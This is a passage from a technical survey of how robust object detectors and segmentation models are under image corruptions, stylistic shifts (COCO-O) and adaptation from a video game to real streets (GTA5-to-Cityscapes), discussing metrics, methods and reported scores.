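The change is more striking on Cityscapes-C. OV-DINO scores slightly lower on clean images than the Faster R-CNN that Michaelis and colleagues trained on Cityscapes, but its mPC is twice as high. Evidently, small objects do not have to make a detector lose two thirds of its clean score.

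RegionCLIP again shows the weakness of rPC. On Cityscapes, it keeps 72.4% of its clean performance under corruption, more than Grounding DINO, but its clean AP is only 3.2, so it detects very little on either clean or corrupted images.

Feng and colleagues credit both architecture and the amount of training data for the better results, but the six detectors differ in both. Pathak and colleagues separate the two factors more clearly. They tested text-prompted detectors on images degraded by pixelation, motion blur and air turbulence, and calculated the share of performance each detector kept, as in rPC. Detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares, even when their other parts and training differed.

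GLEE is a useful case because its three sizes share a design and training data but have different backbones. After full training, the version with a ResNet backbone scored 53.7 on clean COCO images and 26.9 on pixelated ones, keeping 50% of its clean score. The two versions with large transformer backbones kept 70% and 84%, and the better one scored 61.7 on clean images and 51.8 on pixelated ones. These figures cover one corruption, so they are not mPC scores. They show that current detectors can do much better on pixelated images than the small Grounding DINO did in Belal and colleagues' tests, although the strength of the pixelation may differ.

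Pathak and colleagues compared the features of clean and damaged images and found the largest differences in the early layers of the backbone. The next stage, which refines the backbone's features, did little to reduce these differences, but the features became more alike in the stage that combines image and text. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the exchange of information between image features at different scales, not to the text, which could restore little of the lost visual information.

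### Adjusting the detector to each image

Test-time adaptation is another way to improve a detector without labelled corrupted images. VLOD-TTA, a method by Belal and colleagues, slightly adjusts a text-prompted detector for each test image, makes a prediction, and then restores the detector's original settings.

The method relies on the hundreds or thousands of boxes that a detector proposes before discarding most of them. For each box $i$, the detector gives a probability $p_{i,k}$ to every class $k$. The entropy $H_i=-\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}$ is high when the probability is spread across many classes. Earlier methods lower the average entropy over all boxes, but this can also increase the detector's confidence in wrong predictions.

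Belal and colleagues give more weight to boxes that belong to large overlapping clusters of the same predicted class, because such clusters are more likely to surround a real object. If $n_i$ is the number of boxes in the cluster of box $i$, the method minimizes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i H_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=n_i^{1.1}.$$

In one example, 167 boxes surround a real person and 45 suggest a dog that is not there, so each person box gets about four times the weight of each dog box. Ordinary entropy minimization falsely detects a dog, while the weighted version finds only the person. The method also chooses the text prompts that best match each image's features.

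VLOD-TTA raised Grounding DINO's average AP on COCO-C from 20.6 to 26.2. A version that initializes some of its settings from the first test image reached 27.3. AP improved most on pixelated images, from 5.3 to 19.7 with the basic method and 25.9 with initialization. The 20.6 baseline comes from a different evaluation than the 32.3 that Feng and colleagues report for Grounding DINO, so the improvement cannot simply be added to their figure.

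The adaptation increased the time per image from 211 to 532 milliseconds on a graphics card, which is a serious drawback for a moving car. The gains were also smaller on real driving images, where AP on BDD100K rose from 16.6 to 18.1.

### Whether detectors have already seen the corruptions

The ban on training with the 15 corruptions makes sense only if researchers know what the training images contain, and they have never fully known this. COCO's own photographs are JPEG files, and a detector trained with random changes in brightness has already trained on something close to a test corruption. The problem is greater for text-prompted detectors. GLIP, for example, was trained partly on 12 million captioned images from the web, where compressed, blurred and grainy photographs are common. Feng and colleagues list the training datasets, but the list doesn't show how many images have each kind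 of damage.

Pathak and colleagues found only a modest relationship between the amount of pretraining data and the share of performance that detectors keep on damaged photographs. On COCO, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.42, compared with 0.68 to 0.78 for model size. The ResNet version of GLEE kept 54% of its performance after its first stage of training, 52% after the second and 50% after the third. These results suggest that adding ordinary images does not by itself protect a detector. Exposure to damaged photographs could still be a cause of the better scores, because the number of training images does not measure how many are damaged. The backbone may also have learned from large image collections before it was trained as part of a detector.

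The pattern of losses is equally ambiguous. Fog and changes in brightness do little harm to Grounding DINO, possibly because both are common in photographs. But they also did relatively little harm to Faster R-CNN in 2019, probably because they leave edges intact.

Training on degraded images can help, at least in a related task. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to warn when an image is too degraded for a detector to be reliable. This is useful because a detector that finds nothing in a blurred image gives the same output as it would for an empty road. They trained the monitor on mixtures of blur, noise, compression and other damage, similar but not identical to the corruptions in the test.

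Becker and colleagues measured the probability that the monitor rates a random degraded image as worse than a random clean one. On corrupted COCO images, this was 89% at the lowest severity and 97% at the highest for one detector. In heavy real snow, rain and fog, it ranged from 64% to 91%, depending on the dataset. Adding simulated weather to the training raised the real-weather range to 72% to 97%. Results on artificially degraded images generally overstated how well the monitor worked in real weather.

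A mixed-to-test comparison would directly measure how exposure to corrupted images affects a detector. Researchers could train the same detector twice, once on ordinary images and once with some of them corrupted, and test both versions on COCO-C. If the second version did much better, most of the first version's drop in accuracy would be due to its unfamiliarity with the corruptions. If it did not, the corrupted images would probably contain too little information for that detector to find the objects. The benchmark's rules exclude the second version from the ranking, but it would still be useful as a control.

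## COCO-O: object detection in drawings, cartoons and bad weather

In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) test detectors on existing pictures from the internet instead of altered COCO photographs. They chose this approach because a computer can blur a photograph of a dog but cannot easily turn the dog into an origami figure or a few lines of ink. They also object that computer alteration leaves noise and artefacts that natural images do not have.

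Earlier collections of found images were narrower, since some contained only road scenes and others used the older Pascal VOC classes. The largest VOC-based collection in Mao and colleagues' comparison has 2,632 images and 10 classes. COCO-O has 6,782 images and keeps all 80 COCO classes, so researchers can test a detector trained on COCO without retraining it.

### Six kinds of image

Mao and colleagues chose six domains that preserve different amounts of an object's colour, texture and shape. The last column of the table gives the AP of a standard Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, which scores 37.4 on COCO.

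| Domain | Contents | Images | Boxes | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Photographs in rain, snow and fog | 961 | 4,509 | 25.1 |
| Painting | Mostly watercolours | 954 | 4,879 | 23.3 |
| Handmake | Origami, toys, sculptures | 961 | 3,266 | 16.3 |
| Cartoon | 2D and 3D animation | 1,996 | 8,774 | 13.9 |
| Tattoo | Drawings on skin | 918 | 1,489 | 10.1 |
| Sketch | Line drawings | 992 | 3,707 | 9.8 |
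| All six | | 6,782 | 26,624 | 16.4 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Faster R-CNN loses 56% of its AP overall, but only a third in bad weather and about three quarters on sketches and tattoos.

Mao and colleagues searched for images by combining the name of a domain with the names of COCO classes. A search for "cartoon dog" mostly returns one large dog in the middle of the picture, so they also searched for combinations such as a dog and a car. They controlled the number of images from each search to keep the classes balanced. They tried several search engines for rare combinations, such as fog with a bowl and a television.

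### What the Fréchet distance measures

Mao and colleagues argue that COCO-O is a larger shift than COCO-C because its Fréchet Inception distance (FID) from ordinary COCO images is 132, compared with 41 for COCO-C. To calculate this distance, a network trained to classify photographs turns every image into a list of features. If the features of the two collections have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, then

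$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 0 and 3 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

As measured with this network, COCO-O as a whole is further from COCO than COCO-C is, but the figures do not show how much of the difference comes from style. COCO-C contains the same scenes as the COCO test photographs, while COCO-O contains different scenes and objects, which would raise its distance from COCO even if every image were a clear photograph.

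FID is also a poor guide to difficulty, because it is computed without boxes or labels. COCO-O has more than three times the FID of COCO-C, but the losses Mao and colleagues report are much closer, at 55.7% and 49.8%. Watercolor2k, a smaller set of paintings, has an FID of 113 and a loss of only 39.1%.

### Effective robustness

As with COCO-C, a high COCO-O score may only reflect good detection in general. To correct for this, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 older detectors. COCO-O AP rose by 0.45 points for each point of COCO AP. *Effective robustness* (ER) is the amount by which a detector exceeds the score that its COCO result predicts:

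$$\text{ER}=\text{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}}-0.45\times\text{AP}_{\text{COCO}}.$$

In the paper's results, Mask R-CNN with a ViT-B backbone scores 51.6 on COCO, so the line predicts 0.45 × 51.6 = 23.2 on COCO-O. It actually scores 24.3, so its effective robustness is 1.1. GLIP-T, which takes text prompts, scores lower on COCO (46.6) but higher on COCO-O (29.1). Its predicted COCO-O score is 21.0, so its effective robustness is 8.1.

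The correction is incomplete. Since the formula has no constant term, effective robustness (ER) equals the COCO score multiplied by the difference between the share of AP the detector keeps and 0.45. If two detectors both keep 60% of their AP, one that scores 40 on COCO has an ER of 6, while one that scores 60 has an ER of 9. The line is also an extrapolation for current models, because the best now exceed 65 on COCO and no model in the comparison that includes the 11 older detectors scored above 51.6.

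### Backbone, head, augmentation and pretraining

Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors. In one set of experiments, they changed one part of Faster R-CNN at a time, including the *neck*, which combines the backbone's features at different scales and passes them to the head.

| Change to Faster R-CNN | COCO AP | COCO-O AP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
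| ResNet-101 backbone | 39.4 | 19.1 | +1.4 |
| PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 |
| NAS-FPN neck | 38.0 | 15.1 | −2.0 |
| Cascade head | 40.3 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Double head | 40.0 | 18.6 | +0.6 |
| Backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 38.9 | 18.7 | +1.2 |
| Whole detector pretrained on Objects365 | 42.1 | 19.3 | +0.3 |

The backbone matters most, as Michaelis and colleagues had found for COCO-C. PVTv2-B2, a transformer, adds 8.2 points on COCO and 8.5 on COCO-O, so the whole improvement carries over. The Cascade head adds 2.9 points on COCO but only 1.8 on COCO-O. The NAS-FPN neck slightly raises the COCO score but lowers the COCO-O score.

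Pretraining the backbone on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, improved effective robustness more than pretraining the whole detector on Objects365, a large set of labelled photographs. Pretraining on Objects365 mainly raised the COCO score. Longer training did not clearly improve robustness.

Augmentation also helped. YOLOX-S, a small fast detector, fell from 19.8 to 17.7 on COCO-O when Mao and colleagues removed MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. Removing random colour changes lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Training Faster R-CNN with the stylized images that Michaelis and colleagues had proposed raised its COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4 but lowered its COCO score by 0.7 points. The gain was larger than on COCO-C, perhaps because the stylized images imitate paintings and COCO-O contains real paintings.

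None of these changes helped as much as training on far more data. Among detectors trained only on COCO and the ordinary version of ImageNet, ViTDet-H was the most robust, scoring 58.7 on COCO and 34.3 on COCO-O. EVA, a foundation model with about a billion parameters, scored 64.2 and 57.8.

### Whether detection transformers are more fragile

The 2023 study's most surprising result concerns DETR, the first detection transformer. Faster R-CNN starts with many candidate boxes at preset positions and then removes duplicates. DETR instead learns a fixed number of "queries", each of which outputs one object or nothing, and training pairs each true object with exactly one query.

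With a ResNet-50 backbone, DETR scored 42.0 on COCO and 17.1 on COCO-O, for an effective robustness of −1.8. Cascade R-CNN with the same backbone scored lower on COCO (40.3) but higher on COCO-O (18.2). Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, scored 44.5 on COCO and 18.5 on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues suspect that DETR's learned queries or one-to-one pairing depend too heavily on the training data, but they did not test this explanation. Training length is another possible cause, because DETR typically needs many more passes through the data than Faster R-CNN.

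The differences are modest. DETR lost 59% of its AP, Deformable DETR 58%, Faster R-CNN 56% and Cascade R-CNN 55%. Both transformers still scored higher than Faster R-CNN on COCO-O, but their gains on COCO did not fully carry over.

Later results give little support for a general weakness in detection transformers. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) compared Faster R-CNN, a recent YOLO detector and three detection transformers, including Deformable DETR. All five lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of their AP on COCO-O. These losses are smaller than those reported in 2023, even for the same kinds of detector, so the two studies probably used different model versions or test settings.

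*DINOv3* (2025) allows a more informative comparison because it lists two detectors with the same backbone, EVA-02, the successor to EVA. EVA-02 scores 64.1 on COCO and 63.6 on COCO-O with a Cascade head, and 65.4 and 63.7 with Co-DETR, a detection transformer. The transformer's advantage shrinks from 1.3 points on COCO to 0.1 on COCO-O, in line with the 2023 finding, but the resulting difference in effective robustness is only 0.4 points.

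Mao and colleagues' own list of strong detectors also supports this. With a large Swin backbone, two descendants of DETR, H-Deformable-DETR and DETA, scored 41.4 and 48.5 on COCO-O. DyHead and CBNetV2, which have the same type of backbone but different heads, scored 35.3 and 39.0. These scores show that a robust detector can have a DETR-style head, but they don't prove that such heads are better, because all four detectors used additional training data, possibly in different amounts.

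The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. A transformer backbone usually helps. A transformer detection head was a slight disadvantage in early models with small backbones, but with a strong backbone, the choice of head makes little difference to the COCO-O score.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Several recent detectors do about as well on COCO-O as on COCO. The figures below for text-prompted detectors come from *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a Meta model that finds every object matching a short phrase. The formula above gives the effective robustness of these detectors.

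| Detector | Text prompts | COCO AP | COCO-O AP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO-T | Yes | 45.7 | 35.3 | 14.7 |
| OWLv2 | Yes | 38.2 | 42.4 | 25.2 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | Yes | 46.1 | 23.9 | 3.2 |
| LLMDet-L | Yes | 55.6 | 49.8 | 24.8 |
| SAM 3 | Yes | 56.4 | 55.7 | 30.3 |
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | No | 65.4 | 63.7 | 34.3 |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | No | 65.6 | 66.4 | 36.8 |

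In tests by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), *GramLoop* raised the DINOv3 detector's COCO-O AP from 66.3 to 66.5 without retraining it, but almost doubled the time per image. The method passes the image features through three of the backbone's 40 layers two extra times, and limits changes to any image patch whose similarity to the other patches would shift a lot.

In the same tests, the DINOv3 detector scores 66.3 on COCO-O and 54.9 on COCO-C, so COCO-C is the harder benchmark for it, even though COCO-C has a much smaller FID. The order was the opposite for Faster R-CNN. A likely reason is that heavy blur and pixelation remove information about small objects, while a clear drawing still has enough detail for a detector to recognize an object once it has learned what drawings look like.

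A detector could score higher on COCO-O than on COCO even if the change in style hurts it, because COCO-O's images are less crowded and may be easier. They have 3.9 boxes each on average, compared with about 7.3 for the COCO validation images that contain labelled objects. Mao and colleagues found that removing some of the single-object images hardly changed the scores of two older detectors, but this does not match the two datasets for crowding or object size. A mixed-to-test comparison would better separate the effect of style from the effects of these differences.

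### Whether drawings are still out-of-distribution

A cartoon is clearly outside the training distribution of a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO photographs, but probably not outside that of a model trained on web images. Mao and colleagues warned in 2023 that large models may do well because their training data already included this kind of image. They found the test images through web searches, so a large web collection may even contain some of them.

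The DINOv3 backbone learned from 1.7 billion unlabelled images, which very likely include drawings. The backbone stayed fixed while the detector learned to place boxes from labelled photographs in Objects365 and COCO. If the unlabelled images do include drawings, testing the detector on COCO-O resembles unsupervised domain adaptation more than domain generalization.

The two OWLv2 results also suggest that training data matter more than the type of detector. The version partly trained on LVIS, which uses COCO's photographs with different labels, scores 7.9 points higher than the other on COCO but 18.5 points lower on COCO-O. If the versions are otherwise alike, specializing in such photographs removed most of the robustness the model had gained from wider training.

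Detectors that use text prompts and web data can still perform poorly on drawings. Belal and colleagues measured an AP of only 17.8 for a small YOLO-World on a set of comics and 24.4 on clip art. Researchers could test the role of web data directly by training the same large backbone with and without drawings in the web data and comparing the two versions on COCO-O.

### Which uses COCO-O represents

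COCO-O is most relevant to software that handles whatever pictures people upload, such as image search or content moderation, where a drawing of a dog usually counts as a dog. In a driverless car, treating a drawing as the real thing could be a fault, because a cartoon person on the side of a bus is not a pedestrian. COCO-O labels human-like cartoon characters as "person", so a detector that ignores them loses points even if ignoring them would be right for its intended use.

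Only COCO-O's weather domain is directly relevant to outdoor cameras, and it makes up one sixth of the overall score. It mixes rain, snow and fog, and its images come from keyword searches instead of a camera running through ordinary days. Someone choosing a detector for a road camera should look at the weather score separately and then test the detector on footage from that camera.

Results on COCO-O also don't show why a detector fails. Zlotnikov and colleagues criticize the benchmark for changing the objects' appearance, the scene and the background together. In their own test, they placed single, unaltered COCO objects on other natural backgrounds. The number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell. Some of the loss on COCO-O may therefore come from unfamiliar surroundings rather than from how the objects are drawn.

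A detector's uncertainty estimates do not reliably show when its accuracy has fallen. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8x and the transformer RT-DETRx with methods that estimate uncertainty from repeated, slightly varied predictions. AP was much lower on the tattoos than on the weather images, but the estimated uncertainty was only slightly higher.

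Chakraborty et al. (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* that moving a detector between datasets collected in different ways is closer to real use than a controlled shift such as COCO-O. SAM 3, for example, scores almost the same on COCO and COCO-O, but on RF100-VL, a collection of datasets that includes specialized subjects, its AP is 15.2 with text prompts alone and 36.5 after fine-tuning on a few labelled examples.

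## GTA5-to-Cityscapes: adapting from a video game to real streets

The GTA5-to-Cityscapes benchmark measures how well a model trained on labelled frames from a video game can segment photographs of real streets. Unlike COCO-C and COCO-O, it also allows training on unlabelled images from the target dataset, which makes the task unsupervised domain adaptation.

A person needs about 90 minutes to label every object and surface in one Cityscapes photograph. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Csurka, Volpi and Chidlovskii, 2021) links the success of adaptation in semantic segmentation to the fact that unlabelled images are much easier to obtain.

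### Labelling a game without its source code

Richter, Vineet and colleagues created the GTA5 dataset in *Playing for Data* (2016). They had no access to the game's code, so they intercepted the communication between the game and the graphics hardware. To draw a frame, a game sends the hardware *meshes* (the shapes of objects), *textures* (the images that cover them) and *shaders* (small programs that calculate how a surface looks).

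The recording software captured every 40th frame and drew it twice, first as the ordinary picture and then with each pixel holding the ID numbers of its mesh, texture and shader. These numbers change whenever the game restarts, so the software replaced them with keys calculated from the content of each mesh, texture or shader.

Neighbouring pixels with the same three keys form a patch. A patch almost always belongs to one type of object, so a person can label it with a click instead of tracing its outline. The software then copies the label to every patch with the same keys in all the frames. It also found 2,295 rules for labelling other patches. For example, if a certain mesh is always a car, the software labels it as a car even when its texture is new.

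The software showed a frame to the annotator only if more than 3% of its area was still unlabeled. After 49 hours of work, 98.3% of the area of 24,966 frames had labels. This is 7 seconds per frame, 771 times faster than labeling Cityscapes.

Richter and colleagues mainly wanted to add game images to real training images. On CamVid, a small dataset of real streets, a model trained on real images had an mIoU of 65.0, and adding the game images raised it to 68.9. A model trained on the game images alone scored 43.6. Methods tested on the adaptation benchmark are designed to reduce this kind of drop without using labels for real images.

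### The adaptation protocol

The finely labelled Cityscapes photographs, taken in Germany and neighbouring regions, are split into 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images. A method trains on the labelled GTA5 frames and the Cityscapes training images without their labels. As Mata, Ranasinghe and Ryoo (2025) explain in *CoPT*, researchers then score the method on the 500 validation images. They do not use the official test set.

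The score is mIoU over the 19 classes the two datasets share: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorbike and bicycle.

Most papers also report results with GTA5 replaced by 9,400 images from SYNTHIA, another synthetic street dataset. SYNTHIA lacks labels for three of the 19 classes (terrain, truck and train), so its scores are averaged over fewer classes and are not comparable with those for GTA5.

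*Semantic Bridging Domains* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter version in which the game images are no longer available when adaptation starts. This could happen if a company shared a trained model but not its data.

### How the game differs from the street

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* that synthetic and real images differ in lighting, texture and contrast. The layout differs too, because the game shows American-style cities and Cityscapes shows mostly German ones. Some classes also fill a larger share of the pixels in one dataset than in the other. A model trained on few examples of a class in the game may rarely predict it in a photograph.

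GTA5's labels follow the game's surfaces exactly, while people drew the Cityscapes labels by hand, not always consistently. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) reports one fence with a label on each bar and another with a single label over the whole fence, as well as a motorbike labelled as a bicycle and a person with no label.

To see how much such differences might matter, Englert and Dubbelman trained a network on labelled real images from several other street datasets. It scored 83.0 on Cityscapes, compared with 85.0 for the same network trained on Cityscapes labels. The two-point difference may come partly from labelling conventions and partly from the remaining shift. An adaptation method that never sees Cityscapes labels can't directly learn their conventions, so even a very good one may not reach 85.0.

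### Matching the two domains with a discriminator

Early methods tried to make a network's outputs look alike on game and real images. AdaptSegNet, from 2018, adds a second network called a *discriminator*. The discriminator looks at a map of predicted classes and estimates the probability $D$ that it came from a game image. The segmentation network $f$ trains on labelled game images $(x_s,y_s)$ and real images $x_t$ to minimize

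$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{seg}}\big(f(x_s),y_s\big)-\lambda\log D\big(f(x_t)\big).$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong classes. The second is small when the discriminator classifies the prediction on a real photograph as a prediction on a game image. The two networks train in turn, so the discriminator keeps improving at distinguishing the two kinds of prediction map. The method assumes that streets have a similar structure in both domains, with sky above buildings and cars on roads, even if their surfaces look different.

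ADVENT, from 2019, gives the discriminator a map of the network's uncertainty instead. The map contains the values $-p_{ik}\log p_{ik}$, where $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ at pixel $i$. A network trained on the game usually makes confident predictions on game images and less confident ones on photographs. To fool the discriminator, the network has to become more confident on photographs.

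In Fan and colleagues' comparison, a network trained only on GTA5 scored 37.1, AdaptSegNet 42.4 and ADVENT 45.5. AdaptSegNet's improvement was very uneven across classes. Road rose from 53.8 to 86.5, car from 44.1 to 73.7 and sidewalk from 15.6 to 36.0. These three classes account for about four fifths of the total gain. Scores fell for six classes, including rider, which dropped from 35.3 to 27.6.

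Fan and colleagues explain that matching the overall distributions of two domains does not guarantee that the classes stay separate. For example, the overall statistics could match even if the features of real sidewalks came to resemble those of game roads. Matching can also hurt when class frequencies differ between the domains, because the predictions should then differ too. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar objection to CORAL.

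### Making game images look real

Image translation changes the training images instead of the features. A network $G$ turns a game frame into something that looks like a photograph, and the segmentation model trains on the result with the original labels. There is no photograph of the same scene to copy, so a common approach is to train a second network $G'$ for the reverse direction and penalize

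$$\lVert G'(G(x_s))-x_s\rVert_1 .$$

This penalty is small when the translated frame keeps enough information to reconstruct the original. It discourages $G$ from replacing a car with a tree, which would make the labels wrong, but does not rule this out.

BDL (2019) alternates between training the translator and the segmentation model, and reached 48.5. FDA (2020) reached 50.5 without a translation network. It splits each image into spatial frequencies and replaces the strength of the lowest ones with their strength in a real photograph. These low frequencies mostly carry overall colour and lighting. Both methods also train on pseudo-labels, so their scores do not measure the effect of translation alone.

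Image translation can correct colours and textures, but it does not change the American street layout or the class frequencies. The stylized training images that Michaelis and colleagues used for COCO-C have a similar limit.

### Training on a teacher's pseudo-labels

Self-training uses a model's own predictions on the target photographs as training labels. In the simplest version, a model trained on the game predicts a class for every pixel in the Cityscapes training images. A new model then trains on both the game labels and these pseudo-labels. It can learn the mistakes in the pseudo-labels and repeat them with more confidence.

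Later methods update the pseudo-labels continuously. They keep two copies of the network. The *student*, with weights $\theta$, learns in the ordinary way. The *teacher*, with weights $\phi$, provides the pseudo-labels, and after each step it moves slightly towards the student:

$$\phi\leftarrow\alpha\phi+(1-\alpha)\theta .$$

With α = 0.999, the teacher is roughly an average of the last thousand versions of the student, so a single bad step hardly affects it.

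Most methods also give less weight to photographs for which the teacher makes more low-confidence predictions. The weight $q$ is the share of pixels for which the teacher's highest class probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.968. If 60% of the pixels in a photograph pass the threshold, its pseudo-labels get a weight of 0.6. This keeps wrong labels from dominating early in training, when the teacher makes many mistakes.

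DACS (2021) added mixing, which cuts some classes, such as cars and signs, out of a game frame and pastes them onto a real photograph. The student then trains on the mixed image, where the pasted pixels have true labels and the rest have pseudo-labels. DACS scored 52.1 with the same type of backbone as AdaptSegNet.

*What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) shows how much these refinements matter by comparing training methods on the same network. The network scored 71.8 when trained on the game alone, 73.6 with the simplest form of self-training and 79.8 with a modern version.

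### DAFormer, HRDA and MIC

Lukas Hoyer, Dengxin Dai and Luc Van Gool developed DAFormer and HRDA in 2022, and MIC with Haoran Wang in 2023. HRDA extends DAFormer, and MIC extends HRDA. Most later methods build on one of the three.

**DAFormer** replaced the older ResNet-101 backbone with MiT-B5, a transformer, and added measures to keep the stronger network from fitting the game too closely. One of them is *rare class sampling*. Let $f_c$ be the share of game pixels that belong to class $c$. Before choosing a training frame, the method picks a class with probability

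$$P(c)=\frac{e^{(1-f_c)/T}}{\sum_{k}e^{(1-f_k)/T}}$$

and then takes a frame that contains it. A smaller $T$ favours rare classes more strongly. With $T=0.1$, a class that covers 1% of the pixels is about 30 times as likely to be picked as one that covers 35%.

Another technique is a *feature distance* loss. It penalizes the network when its features for objects such as buses move too far from those of a network trained on ImageNet, a dataset with many photographs of real objects.

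DAFormer scored 68.3, 16.2 points above DACS, but the two have different backbones. Later experiments give some idea of what each part contributes. DAFormer scored 64.2 with MiT-B2, a smaller version of its backbone. *OMUDA* (Ou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which builds on DAFormer, scored 71.6 with rare class sampling and 69.8 with uniform sampling. The feature distance loss does not suit every backbone. Englert and Dubbelman found that it lowered the score from 78.1 to 74.0 with a backbone pretrained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Their version, which compares features with those of the larger pretrained network, raised the score to 79.1. It needs no labels, so it also works on real photographs.

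DAFormer halves the width and height of the Cityscapes photographs to save memory, so a pole four pixels wide becomes two pixels wide. **HRDA** instead takes a large crop at low resolution, which shows the surroundings, and a small crop at high resolution, which shows detail. It learns which crop's prediction to use at each place in the image.

HRDA scored 73.8, and its gains over DAFormer include thin and small objects. Traffic signs rose from 59.4 to 69.3, traffic lights from 55.8 to 63.9 and poles from 49.6 to 57.1. However, in Englert and Dubbelman's tests on a newer backbone, HRDA's design took almost three times as long per image as a simpler one with the same score.

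**MIC** (masked image consistency) covers random square patches of a real photograph, typically 70% of the area, and trains the student to match the teacher's class predictions for the complete photograph. The student can label a hidden patch only from its surroundings. Learning to do this helps where appearance alone is ambiguous, since a grey surface could be road or sidewalk depending on what is next to it.

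With all the parts together, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_S+q\,\mathcal L_T+q\,\mathcal L_M+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{FD},$$

where $\mathcal L_S$ covers labelled game images, $\mathcal L_T$ images with pseudo-labels, $\mathcal L_M$ masked photographs and $\mathcal L_{FD}$ the feature distance. MIC raised the score from 73.8 to 75.9. Sidewalk improved from 74.4 to 80.1, while road was already at 96.4 and gained only one point.

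### Methods that build on MIC

*Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) hides parts of the network's internal features instead of parts of the photograph. A small extra network fills in the missing features, and the model learns to predict the right classes from the result. The extra network is not needed after training, so it does not slow the finished model.

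This raised MIC from 75.9 to 77.5 and DACS from 52.1 to 55.9. The gain depended on filling in the hidden features, because hiding them alone slightly lowered the DACS score. The method added 3.8 points to DACS when applied to real photographs, but only 0.8 when applied to game images.

*AFRDA* (Khan, Pushp and Liu, 2025) uses the low-resolution predictions to determine which high-resolution details to emphasize, and reaches 76.6. Mata and colleagues' method, also built on MIC, encourages the relationships between classes in the image features to resemble those between text descriptions of the same classes, since the word "car" is the same for real and rendered cars.

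### Scores by method and backbone

The table combines results from Fan et al., Zhou et al., Khan et al., and Englert and Dubbelman. ResNet-101 and MiT-B5 are pretrained on ImageNet, and DINOv2-L is the large version of the foundation model DINOv2.

| Method | Backbone | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| GTA5 only, no adaptation | ResNet-101 | 37.1 |
| AdaptSegNet (2018) | ResNet-101 | 42.4 |
| ADVENT (2019) | ResNet-101 | 45.5 |
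| PatchAlign (2019) | ResNet-101 | 46.5 |
| DACS (2021) | ResNet-101 | 52.1 |
| Fan and colleagues, with self-training (2026) | ResNet-101 | 54.4 |
| CACP (2025) | ResNet-101 | 62.6 |
| MIC (2023) | ResNet-101 | 64.2 |
| DAFormer (2022) | MiT-B5 | 68.3 |
| HRDA (2022) | MiT-B5 | 73.8 |
| MIC (2023) | MiT-B5 | 75.9 |
| AFRDA (2025) | MiT-B5 | 76.6 |
| MIC with masked features (2025) | MiT-B5 | 77.5 |
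| GTA5 only, no adaptation | DINOv2-L | 71.8 |
| VFM-UDA++ (2025) | DINOv2-L | 79.8 |
| Trained on Cityscapes labels | DINOv2-L | 85.0 |

The last three rows allow the test-to-test comparison that Koh and colleagues could not make for WILDS. The shift from game to street lowers this network's score by 85.0 − 71.8 = 13.2 points, and adaptation recovers 8.0 of them. The comparison is inexact because GTA5 has about eight times as many labelled images as the Cityscapes training set.

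The same method can have different scores in different papers. ProDA, a self-training method from 2021, scores 53.7 in Fan and colleagues' table and 57.5 in several others, probably because the higher score includes extra training stages.

### What the mean hides

Trains are the clearest example of a class whose performance mIoU can hide. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, the network trained only on GTA5 had an IoU of 0.1 on trains. AdaptSegNet reached 3.9, ADVENT 1.7 and DACS 0.0. DAFormer then reached 65.1, HRDA 75.9 and MIC 80.4. With 19 classes, a rise from 0 to 80 in one class adds 4.2 points to the mean, which is more than the difference between HRDA and the best MiT-B5 score in the table.

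The train class is defined differently in the two datasets, which is one likely cause of the early failures. In Cityscapes it includes trams, which look much like buses. Trains are also rare, so the network has few examples to learn from.

Self-training can make the problem worse. If the teacher never predicts a train, no pseudo-label contains one, and the student learns to label trains as other classes. In Fan and colleagues' own method, an added stage of self-training lowered the IoU for trains from 10.8 to 0.2. The mean IoU still rose from 53.1 to 54.4 because other classes improved, so the mean alone would not show that the model had almost stopped recognizing trains.

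Rare classes also make the score less stable. Ou and colleagues found that results vary more between training runs for classes with fewer pixels. HRDA's published IoU for trains is 75.9, but Khan and colleagues got 68.0 when they ran it themselves. This class accounts for more than half of the 0.75-point difference between their mIoU and the published one.

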